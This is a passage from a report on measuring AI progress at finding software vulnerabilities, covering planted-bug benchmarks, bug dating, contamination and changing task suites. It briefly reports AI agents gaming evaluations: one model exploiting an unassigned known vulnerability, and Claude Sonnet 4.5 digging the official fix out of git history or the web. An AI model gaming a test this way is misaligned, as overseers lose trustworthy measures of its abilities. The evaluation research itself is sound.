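*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, added a second filter that works in the opposite direction. It tests models on nine bugs that Mythos found and that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognize when pointed at them. This filter would have excluded any bug that only Mythos could understand, which may make the older models look closer to Mythos than they are. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine in a single run each.

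It is also common to test a system on code that another system has already searched. AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search and fixes there. Like AISLE's August scan of curl, this shows that Mythos had missed some bugs, but not that AISLE's system is better.

OpenAI's internal set of hacking puzzles has the same bias in favor of newer models. OpenAI built it from 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7%. Choosing such puzzles is a sensible way to avoid saturation, but it leaves out the ones GPT-5.3-Codex was good at, so the set shows a larger gap between the two models than a typical collection would.

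Mythos has sometimes looked ordinary on bugs that weren't picked from its own finds. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on known cases of a type of web vulnerability that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of bugs found, and a Claude model from the previous generation found 69% more. This comparison isn't clean either, because Semgrep ran Mythos in a product that looks for many types of vulnerability at once, and graded its answers with an AI judge while using fixed matching rules for the other models. The benchmark also covers only one type of bug, which is very different from the memory errors in Anthropic's announcement.

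## Bugs put back into current code

Putting fixed bugs back into a recent version of a program gives testers known bugs in up-to-date code. A frozen old version also has known bugs, but its code is outdated, and the bugs in the current version are unknown. Researchers developed this method to compare fuzzers, years before language models could search for vulnerabilities.

### How to put a bug back

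Magma, a collection of test programs for fuzzers, uses real bugs that researchers put back by hand. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a bug from the project's bug reports and find the change that fixed it.
2. Undo that change in the latest version. A fix may be spread over several commits, and one commit may fix several bugs, so someone has to pick out the right lines.
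3. Work out the exact condition under which the bug does harm, and add a check for that condition, called a *canary*, just before the faulty code.
4. Confirm that some input can still trigger the bug, because later changes to the program may have made this impossible.

Suppose the faulty line divides a number by a × b. Dividing by zero is an error, so the canary tests whether a or b is zero. Each time the program reaches this line, the canary records the bug as *reached* and, if a or b is zero, also as *triggered*. Magma counts *detected* bugs separately, because a fuzzer can trigger a bug without detecting it.

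A triggered bug can corrupt the program's memory and accidentally set off other canaries, so Magma stops recording after the first triggered bug in each run.

### What a frozen old version lacks

An old version of a program contains only bugs that were in the code at the same time. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, which uses old versions, has 47 bugs in 24 programs, or about two per program. The first version of Magma had 118 bugs in seven programs, or about 17 per program, because it could put bugs from different years into the same code.

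The current version also no longer contains the other vulnerabilities made public since the old version came out. This makes it harder for a model that fails to exploit its assigned vulnerability to use a different known one instead, as GPT-6 Astra did.

Hazimeh and colleagues also describe depletion, which they call *version divergence*. Putting the fixed bugs back reverses it.

In the invented codebase, the maintainers fixed the 85 bugs that the old model had found, and developers added 60 easy ones. With the 85 put back, the current code has 160 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. In one attempt each, the old model would find 133 of these on average and the new model 182. The new model's true lead on this code is therefore a ratio of 1.37, lower than the 1.47 on the original code because a larger share of the bugs are easy.

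Both models still have to search the same restored version. If the testers later move the bugs to a newer release, they have a new target and need to run both models again.

### From invented bugs to real ones

The first large collections of planted bugs were artificial. LAVA, a tool that Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues presented in *LAVA* (2016), looks for bytes in an input file that a program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that makes a later memory operation go out of bounds if those bytes have a particular value. In one example the value spells "lava", which a random four-byte value would match about once in 4.3 billion tries.

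LAVA took about 15 seconds to add a bug to a program of 13,000 lines, while another team had needed six months to collect fourteen well-documented real bugs. LAVA's researchers put thousands of bugs into eight real programs. They argued that the bugs were realistic because they sat deep inside the programs and real inputs triggered them. The bugs were hard to find at first; many popular tools detected only 2% of them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*.

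Later fuzzers could find such bugs, but critics doubted that this ability carried over to real ones. LAVA's best-known collection has 2,265 bugs, all of the same simple type. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. In sixteen targets with mostly LAVA-made bugs, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known real bugs.

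The planted bugs tended to be in code that the program runs on ordinary inputs, which probably made them easier to find. Newer versions of LAVA produced bugs that were harder to find, but still easier than the real ones. Because no fuzzer found a real bug, the experiment can't show whether the fuzzer that was best at finding planted bugs was also best at finding real ones.

Magma avoids invented bugs but needs a lot of manual work. FixReverter, which Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) describe in *FixReverter*, automates part of it. The researchers studied 814 vulnerabilities and found that the fixes for 170 of them followed three patterns:

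- a new check that stops the program from continuing with a dangerous value;
- an extra condition on an existing check;
- a new check that replaces a dangerous value with a safe one.

FixReverter searches a program for code that looks like one of these fixes and undoes it, even if the code was never added as a fix. The resulting bugs resemble real programming mistakes but cover only a few kinds, since 155 of the 170 vulnerabilities matched the first pattern.

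| Source of the bugs | Programs | Bugs | Triggered by fuzzers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly LAVA, tested by Bundt and colleagues | 10 | 978 | 828 (85%) |
| Magma 1.3, real bugs put back by hand | 9 | 127 | 43 (34%) |
| FixReverter, checks removed automatically | 10 | About 7,900 | 219 (3%) |

The percentages come from different fuzzers run for different amounts of time, so they give only a rough idea of difficulty. FixReverter's figure is also low because nobody knows how many of its bugs can be triggered at all. Another 221 crashes needed a combination of its bugs.

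### Old bugs stop working

Two undergraduates without security experience added more than 60 bugs to Magma in a semester, but keeping the bugs working is much slower. By the 2025 update, 57 of Magma's 138 bugs could no longer be applied because the surrounding code had changed. The team repaired most of them and dropped 11, according to *The Impact of Magma*. The updated set still separates fuzzers well. In 24-hour runs, one fuzzer triggered 40 bugs, another 28 and a third 10.

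*In the Magma chamber* (2025) describes an attempt to move 32 of the bugs into the latest versions of their programs, four years after Magma's release. Undoing the original fix was enough for 17. Nine more worked once the researchers had also undone later changes, and they gave up on the other six. The work took more than a year. About half of the changes that blocked a bug had improved how the program checked or processed its input, which gave it protection beyond the original fix.

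The researchers tried only one known triggering input per bug, so some bugs that failed to trigger may still be triggered by a different input. Some revived bugs also conflicted with each other. Reviving one bug in the programming language Lua made most of the project's own tests fail, so a model that ran those tests would soon detect a problem.

A bug that no input can trigger counts as a failure for both generations. This leaves the ratio between their scores unchanged but lowers the maximum score, so a model that scores 80% may already have found every bug that can be triggered. The bugs that survive longest are probably in code that has changed little, which makes the target less typical of current code than you would expect from its version number.

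### Planted bugs for AI systems

The largest test of AI on planted bugs so far is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that found and fixed vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. The final in August 2025 had seven teams and 63 planted vulnerabilities in programs such as curl and Wireshark. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities. They avoided restoring the originals because AI models might have seen them in training.

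Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 bugs (86%) and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presents the 86% as an increase from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. Like the Firefox counts, this comparison does not isolate improvement in the AI models, because much else changed between the rounds.

DARPA (2024) announced that teams in the semifinal found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 59 challenges from five projects for that round, while the final drew on more than twenty projects. The finalists had also had another year to improve their harnesses, and they had larger budgets, with $50,000 each for AI models and $85,000 for computing. However, the semifinal had cut the field from 42 teams to seven, which would tend to lower the final's percentages because they count a vulnerability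 if any team found it.

DARPA first reported 70 planted vulnerabilities, of which the systems had found 54, or 77%. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised the success rate by nine percentage points even though the systems had found no additional vulnerabilities.

*ZeroDayBench* is a smaller test in which models have to find and patch 22 novel critical vulnerabilities in open-source software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks on their own. They date from late 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. They also come from three different companies, so comparing them doesn't measure progress between generations.

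### Bugs missing from the answer key

Current programs contain real bugs as well as planted ones. The AIxCC systems found 18 real bugs in the final, and the scoring gave credit for them (*PatchIsland*, 2026). A test that counts only planted bugs would have given no credit for these finds.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this can change which system looks best. Its harness, Code-Augur, makes the model write down its assumptions whenever it judges a piece of code to be safe. A fuzzer then tries to break those assumptions. The team compared Code-Augur with other harnesses on 24 real, recently disclosed bugs in nine projects, and also counted every other bug the systems could demonstrate in those projects.

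| Harness and model | Known bugs, of 24 | Other bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Code-Augur, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 11 | 19 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code finds more of the known bugs than Code-Augur (10 to 8) but fewer bugs overall (36 to 58). The ranking of the two models within Code-Augur also reverses, with DeepSeek finding one more known bug than Claude but nine fewer bugs in total.

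Neither ranking is very reliable. A difference of one or two known bugs could easily be chance. The total depends heavily on two programs. Of Code-Augur's 50 other bugs with Claude, 37 came from four versions of gpsd, which handles GPS data, and 24 of Claude Code's 26 came from assimp, a library for 3D models. Without gpsd, Claude Code would lead by 33 to 19. The same gpsd bug may also have been counted in more than one version. Luo and colleagues told bugs apart by where the program crashed, which can split one bug into several or merge different ones.

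The results clearly show that most of what these systems found was missing from the answer key, so a score based only on known bugs can easily put the wrong system first. It can also distort the size of a gain. In the restored version of the invented codebase, the new model's lead is 1.37 over all bugs but 1.21 over the 85 restored ones, the same as on the frozen set built from those bugs.

Magma's designers planned for this by adding newly found bugs to the benchmark. Testers comparing two generations should add the bugs that either model finds, then score both models against the longer list. Adding only the newer model's finds would favor that model, as in the tests built from Mythos's bugs.

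### How a planted bug gives itself away

Fuzzers don't read comments or function names, so the designers of the early collections had little reason to hide planted bugs from a reader. A language model would find many of them with a simple text search:

- LAVA uses functions called `lava_set` and `lava_get`.
- Magma's canary is a call to `magma_log` that contains the exact condition for triggering the bug.
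- FixReverter can leave `if (0)` where a check used to be.
- In one example from *In the Magma chamber*, a line of the removed fix is still there as a comment, with the vulnerability's catalog number next to it.

Magma discusses the risk that canaries give hints to fuzzers. It considers using two builds of each program, one with canaries and one without, but rejects the idea because keeping them synchronized would be too complicated and slow. Using two builds is much easier with a language model, which can search clean source code and submit an input for the grader to run on a separate build with the canaries.

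Clean source code can still reveal the bug if the model has something to compare it with. A model with internet access could download the official release and list every difference, one of which would be the planted bug. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access and removing the project's change history, but they can't stop a model from remembering the official code.

Some tests deliberately provide the comparison. In 32 of the 48 scored AIxCC challenges, the systems received a proposed change to a program and looked for vulnerabilities in it. Thirty of the 63 planted vulnerabilities were in such changes. The changes with planted vulnerabilities had between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without had from 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have guessed from the size alone whether a change contained a planted vulnerability. *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes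 an AIxCC task in which teams had to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability. Reviewing changes is a useful skill, but it requires much less searching than reviewing a whole program.

Memorization is the harder problem when comparing generations. The newer model is more likely to have been trained on descriptions of the original fix, and it may have memorized the official code well enough to detect a missing check. Either would exaggerate its measured improvement. Hand-written variants, such as those in AIxCC, help with memorized fixes but only partly with memorized code. Testers can also check for remembered or guessed answers by giving both models the code with the fix in place, as AISLE did with the FreeBSD bug.

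### Are planted bugs too easy?

Code-Augur with Claude found 33 of 39 planted AIxCC vulnerabilities (85%), but only 8 of the 24 real bugs (33%). The other harnesses showed a similar drop. The two sets come from mostly different projects, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits what Bundt and colleagues found with fuzzers.

Sets of real bugs that testers put back into current code are biased toward bugs that are easy to find, just as frozen sets are. Magma's check that a bug still works can add to this bias. Hazimeh and colleagues used fuzzers to find inputs that trigger the bugs, and they acknowledge that this may favor bugs that fuzzers can find. They don't consider it a problem because they add any new triggering input to the benchmark, but this doesn't help with bugs that nobody has managed to trigger.

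This bias usually makes the newer model's gain look smaller, while memory makes it look larger, so a set of reintroduced bugs could understate or overstate the gain.

### No comparison of two generations yet

None of these studies compares two generations of one company's models on the same set of reintroduced bugs. Luo and colleagues come closest in method, because they kept the harness and the code the same and changed only the model. But they compared Claude with DeepSeek, which come from different companies.

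The AIxCC material would be a reasonable starting point. DARPA has arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open source, and Luo and colleagues have already run the winning system, Atlantis, with two different models. Someone could run Atlantis with an older and a newer model from the same company on the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities. Most of the challenges that Luo and colleagues used became public only in May 2026, so the best models to compare are two whose training data ends before then.

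## Vulnerabilities in newly written code

New code tends to make a newer model look better than it is, because it contains easy bugs that the older model never had a chance to find. In the invented codebase, 57 of the 104.5 bugs the newer model found were in the new code, and the other 47.5 were in code that the older model had already searched.

Testers who know when each bug entered the code can separate the two groups. The old model missed all 47.5 of the older bugs, just as the May scan of curl missed at least 21 vulnerabilities that were already there. The 57 in new code are little help in measuring the gain until someone runs the old model on that code too, where it would find 48. Leaving out the 57 would lower the ratio from 1.23 to 0.56, further from the true 1.47, because nothing would offset the depletion.

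Dates would also help with Firefox, where the published counts don't show how many of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 vulnerabilities are younger than Firefox 150.

### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

The usual method for dating a bug is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It starts from the commit that fixed the bug and finds the earlier commit that last touched each line the fix deleted or changed. It treats those earlier commits as the source of the bug.

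Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, describe two weaknesses. Some of the deleted lines may have nothing to do with the bug, and a fix that only adds lines has no deleted lines to trace. The second weakness is serious in security work, where a fix often only adds a missing check.

Moved code causes a third problem. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VICBench*, give the example of pac4j, a Java login library that accepted unsigned login tokens. The flaw dates from August 2016, but a developer moved the code to a new file in November 2018. Two automatic methods traced the flaw back only to that move because they couldn't follow the code across files. Testers with a 2017 snapshot would have called the bug new, although a model could have found it in that snapshot. Some versions of SZZ also make bugs look younger than they are, because they pick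 the candidate commit closest to the fix. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) considers this choice unsuitable for vulnerabilities.

Tracing can also make a bug look too old. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change altered which kind of index the program expected for a table, but an existing caller kept passing the old kind. If a fix corrected the caller, tracing the corrected lines would date the bug to before the change that caused it.

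Researchers measure these methods with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method names most of the right commits and few wrong ones. On bugs from the Linux kernel, the 2005 method scores 0.54, the best method of 2025 scores 0.64, and Risse and Böhme's AI agent scores 0.81. *TraceVIC* (2026) reports 0.846 for another recent method on four C and C++ projects. Two automatic methods scored only 0.33 and 0.40 on a set built by Lu and colleagues, which includes larger and more complicated fixes. Even Lu and colleagues' human annotator and AI agent named the same commit in only 71 of 100 cases.

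In these scores, a date counts as correct only if it comes from the exact commit that introduced the bug. To compare two models, testers only need to know whether the bug was already in the code on the day of the earlier test. A dating error matters only if it puts the bug's introduction on the wrong side of that day, so dating is probably more reliable for this purpose than for finding the exact commit.

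### Was the bug already in the snapshot?

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) study this question directly in *PROBE*. They took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as of January 1, 2025. An AI model then identified every bug the maintainers fixed in the next 18 months of commits. Most of these bugs are unrelated to security.

| Stage | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| Bugs fixed in the 18 months | 4,763 |
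| Affected code located in the snapshot | 3,345 |
| Bug judged present in the snapshot | 2,501 |
| Duplicates merged | 2,457 |

An AI agent made the judgment in the third row. It could read the project's full history and run the old code. It had to say whether the snapshot would crash or give a wrong result on some input that was possible at the time. The instructions let it reject a bug on only four grounds:

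- the condition that triggers the bug arrived after the snapshot;
- the old code rejected the input on purpose;
- the fix added a capability that the project had never promised;
- the code that the fix changed didn't exist yet.

For the first ground, the agent looked for the commit that introduced the condition and used git, the version-control program, to check whether that commit was in the snapshot's history. If it couldn't establish any of the four grounds, it kept the bug.

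This rule makes some new bugs look old. The step before it also misclassifies some old bugs as new. It dropped any bug whose affected lines the pipeline couldn't find in the snapshot, even though a developer might only have moved old code to another file. Together, the two steps removed 2,262 bugs, or 47%. Some of those were old bugs in moved code and others were not real bugs, so the share that was new is probably lower than that. It could still be large enough to matter in a comparison over 18 months.

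Checks on the final set show how hard it is to judge which bugs belong in it. A second AI review rejected 8.5% of the bugs because they were too new, weren't defects or had a wrong location or description. A person checked 100 bugs from the set and rejected 12. The AI review rejected 17 of the same 100, including only six of the 12 that the person rejected.

Every model searched the same snapshot, so new code can't explain differences between them. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.4 found 11.0% of the bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9%, about 1.5 times as many, at nearly the same cost. That gap is far larger than the differences Paina and colleagues saw when they repeated runs of two other models. Sol also reported 1.6 times as many findings, so its reports were no more likely than GPT-5.4's to match a bug that maintainers later fixed. However, a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched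 findings as real. The panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings that both could decide.

If a bug hasn't been fixed yet, testers can't use the fix to trace when the bug was introduced. If a model supplies an input that triggers the bug, they can try the same input on the older snapshot. A crash with the same cause would show that the bug was already there. The absence of a crash is weaker evidence that the bug is new, because the old version may need a slightly different input to trigger it.

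### Reviewing a change before it is merged

Yang and colleagues built the SecPRBench benchmark from real code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. Its 265 cases come from nine projects, including Firefox, curl and OpenSSL. In each case, the model receives the change, the developer's message and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. It has no access to the internet or the project's history.

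To confirm that a change introduced its bug, the team usually ran one triggering input on three versions of the code. The failure had to be absent before the change, present after it and absent again after the fix. This shows when the bug was introduced much more reliably than tracing lines of code does. The team accepted 217 cases through automatic checks of this kind, and people judged the other 48 from the code and any available test results.

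OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 202 of the 265 vulnerabilities (76.2%), a clear improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 148 (55.8%). That is 1.36 times as many, with the same code, harness and effort setting. GPT-6 Sol found 58 bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. For comparison, switching GPT-5.6 Sol to a harness designed for security work lowered its score by 8.3 points.

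The result applies to reviewing code changes. The typical change touched four files and 173 lines, so the models had far less to search than in a scan of all of Firefox. They also had to explain the flaw correctly to an AI judge. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave a different cause, so scores would have been much higher if the grader had checked only the file.

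Yang and colleagues also found no clear link in SecPRBench between how long a bug had survived and whether a model caught it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that bugs that survive for years are harder to find. The study didn't adjust for project or type of bug, and showing a model the faulty change removes much of the difficulty of finding an old bug in a large program.

### Correcting for a changing mix of bugs

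SecPRBench covers fixes from January 2025 to June 2026, so Yang and colleagues could also compare results over time. Models found a larger share of the more recently fixed bugs. But the mix of projects and bug types also changed, and some types are easier to find. On average, the eight models found 73% of memory-safety bugs and 52% of logic errors.

Suppose a model always finds 75% of memory bugs and 50% of logic errors. One period has 40 memory bugs and 60 logic errors, and the next has 80 and 20. The model's score rises from 60% to 70%, although it is no better at finding either type.

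The correction divides the cases into groups by project and bug type. It keeps only the groups that occur in every period and gives each group the same weight throughout:

adjusted score for a period = Σ (group's weight × share found in that group and period)

Each group's weight is its share of all the cases kept, with the periods combined. In the example, memory bugs get a weight of 60% and logic errors 40%, so the adjusted score is 65% in both periods.

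For the comparison by half-year, this left 201 of the 265 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the raw rise depends on the case mix. Some of the adjusted trends also change direction if every group must have at least two cases in each period, which means that a few individual cases determined the result. So the data don't establish that newer bugs are easier or harder for these models.

The team used the same correction to test for contamination. If a model has memorized published fixes, it should do worse on bugs that developers fixed after its knowledge cutoff.

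| Model | Cutoff | Change in score after the cutoff (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | −9.6 | −22.0 to +2.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | January 2026 | −9.7 | −22.4 to +2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | −7.3 | −17.6 to +3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | April 2026 | +2.6 | −5.7 to +11.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | May 2026 | −6.5 | −26.5 to +13.9 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is clear. Four of the five are negative, but the models were tested on largely the same bugs, so the negative results aren't four independent signs of contamination. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a large effect. GPT-6 Sol did no worse after its cutoff, which makes memory a less likely explanation for its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

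### Kept, closed or new

Another way to handle changing code is to make the change part of the test. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the model gets a list of the known vulnerabilities in one commit and must update it for a later commit. A vulnerability is *kept* if it is still there, *closed* if developers have removed it and *new* if it appears only on the later list. The score is the average of the shares the model gets right in the three classes, so a large class can't dominate it. depthfirst sells security software and ranks its own system alongside other companies' models.

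The label "new" means only that a vulnerability was missing from the first list. depthfirst didn't check that it was absent from the earlier code, so an old bug discovered between the two commits would count as new. That is acceptable for testing whether a model notices unfamiliar bugs, but it would exaggerate the effect of new code in a comparison between generations.

depthfirst also estimates how likely a file is to contain another old vulnerability after people have fixed one there. It uses this to decide which files are safe enough for counting false alarms. The estimate comes from 11,965 known vulnerabilities and 425 later reports of another one in the same file:

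risk after t quiet days = 1 − (1 − π) / S(t)

Here π is the chance at the start that the file contains another old vulnerability, and S(t) is the share of files with no report of one by day t. The formula works because files without another old vulnerability never have one reported, so they make up (1 − π) / S(t) of the files with no report by day t.

With π set at 10%, the estimated risk in popular projects starts near 8% and falls below 2% after about 500 quiet days. The fall is more believable than the percentages, which depend on the assumed value of π. At that value, a 2% risk means that about 92% of the files had stayed quiet. If π were 20%, the same share of quiet files would give a risk of 13%.

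Line tracing, which depthfirst used to decide whether a later vulnerability was old, adds another error. If developers had moved the code, an old vulnerability could look new and drop out of the count, which would make both S(t) and the estimated risk too high. The estimate is also an average over many files, so it is too low for a file that has had no new reports only because nobody has searched it well. Still, the falling risk fits the idea that old code has fewer findable bugs left, while new code hasn't yet had the same scrutiny.

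### Does AI-written code have more bugs?

AI now writes part of the new code that models search. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that, in open-source projects with at least one recognizable AI commit, the AI share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. If AI-written code has more bugs than human code, new code inflates a newer model's bug count more than it used to.

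Khosravani and Mockus's results suggest the opposite. They looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the commit before the fix. If AI commits caused bugs as often as other commits, their share of these earlier commits should roughly match their share of all commits. Instead, Claude Code's commits came just before a fix 0.33 times as often as expected, OpenHands's 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times.

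This measure is rough. It counts only fixes by people, so it misses bugs that agents both introduced and fixed. There could be many of these, since 55% of Claude Code's commits have bug-fix words in their messages. Recent AI commits have also had less time for their bugs to be found. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to proposed changes and found only a small difference in favor of the agents.

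Other evidence makes AI code look worse. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a study of 470 proposed changes by CodeRabbit, a maker of code-review software, that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 CVEs to AI coding tools by March 2026, but calculating a rate would require knowing how much code those tools had written. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) ran automatic checks on about 300,000 AI commits and found that the share introducing at least one issue ranged from 7.5% to 14.8%, depending on the assistant. Those figures cover only AI commits, and many of the issues concern style or maintenance.

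The answer may also depend on the tool and the programming language. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared about 34,000 changes by five agents with 4,000 by people in the same projects. On several measures, the agents differed more from each other than from the people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that security differences varied by language.

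These studies disagree, and most count general defects or warnings rather than vulnerabilities per line, which is the measure that matters here. They are too weak to show whether AI authorship increases or reduces the bias from new code. The amount of code may matter more. depthfirst quotes GitHub's figure that developers pushed 25% more commits in 2025 than in 2024. Bugs per commit would have had to fall by 20% to keep the number of new bugs the same.

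How easy the new bugs are to find also matters, and Sun and colleagues' experiments are more informative on this point. The researchers gave agents the same 20 coding tasks in real C and C++ projects twice, once when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once when it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure, because the agents often copied the flawed pattern. Fixing old bugs can therefore reduce the number of new ones.

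When Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. They knew exactly which code to check, so they would find fewer flaws if they had to search a whole program. But if many AI-written vulnerabilities are this easy for a model to recognize, the older model would probably find a lot of them too, and finding them would be poor evidence that a newer model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

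## Coding benchmarks whose tasks, tests and repositories change

AI companies also compare models on ordinary programming tasks, where a model has to fix a bug or add a feature that someone has described. Each model gets a fresh copy of the code, so a task can be reused after one model solves it. The comparison can still be misleading if the tasks, the tests that grade them or the information available to the models changes between generations.

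### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues (reports of bugs or missing features) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write the change without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

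In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Some tests in the original set could fail depending on the operating system or the version of Python. Freezing only a project's own code doesn't prevent this, because a correct fix may fail if testers rebuild an old project with newer libraries.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. Other tests checked for behavior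 not described in the issue, because the original change had fixed several issues at once.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If solving them required prior knowledge of the fixes, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score achieved. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The task uses code from before that release, but the model's training data extends beyond it.

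Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. This doesn't prove the whole rise came from memory, since earlier models had probably seen some of the answers too. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Nobody knows how much this helped each model, so a difference of a few points on SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence of a gain. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorization.

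Later changes can also reach a model through the copy of the project it works on. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, showed this by leaving one project's full change history in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the history for an older issue mentioned in the bug report and found a commit containing the same change as the official fix. In another case, it had web access and downloaded the official fix. The team's normal setup blocks the web tools and replaces the history with a single commit. Such a leak may help one generation more than the other, because a more capable agent is probably better at finding it.

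### Rolling benchmarks

LiveCodeBench continually adds problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench continually adds issues from GitHub projects, to avoid testing models on tasks whose answers they may have seen in training. Both record when each task appeared, so testers can pick a window of tasks newer than a model's training data.

Each new window also changes the target. Suppose an older model solves 40% of the spring tasks and a newer model solves 44% of the autumn tasks. The four-point gap depends on the tasks as well as the models. If the older model solves only 30% of the autumn tasks, those tasks were harder, and the newer model's gain on them is 14 points. If the older model solves 48% of the autumn tasks, they were easier, and the newer model is four points worse on them.

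Unless testers rerun the older model on the newer tasks, a leaderboard that lists each model's score on the tasks current at its release can't separate improvement between models from changes in task difficulty. Running the newer model on the older spring tasks is less useful, because it may have trained on the solutions. Adjusting for the mix of tasks, as Yang and colleagues did for vulnerabilities, corrects only for the differences that testers have recorded.

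A rolling benchmark takes more work to maintain than a frozen one because every old model still in the comparison must be rerun for each new window. Once a company withdraws a model, that model's scores can't be updated.

### How far METR's results moved when the tasks changed

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has measured how much a new set of tasks shifts results. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is based on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the successes. The curve is equivalent to

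chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task.

In January METR (2026) replaced its first set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or the estimated human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

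| Model | Horizon on first suite (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is 1.5 times o3's on the old suite and 1.8 times o3's on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new result with o3's old one would give a ratio of 2.3. This is higher than either because both models did better on the new suite, but only GPT-5's result would include that gain.

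Chance and METR's move from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a program called Inspect also contributed to the changes in the table. METR ran three models on both suites in both programs, so readers can separate the effect of the suite from that of the software.

| Model | Vivaria, first suite | Vivaria, version 1.1 | Inspect, first suite | Inspect, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (minutes) | 9.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
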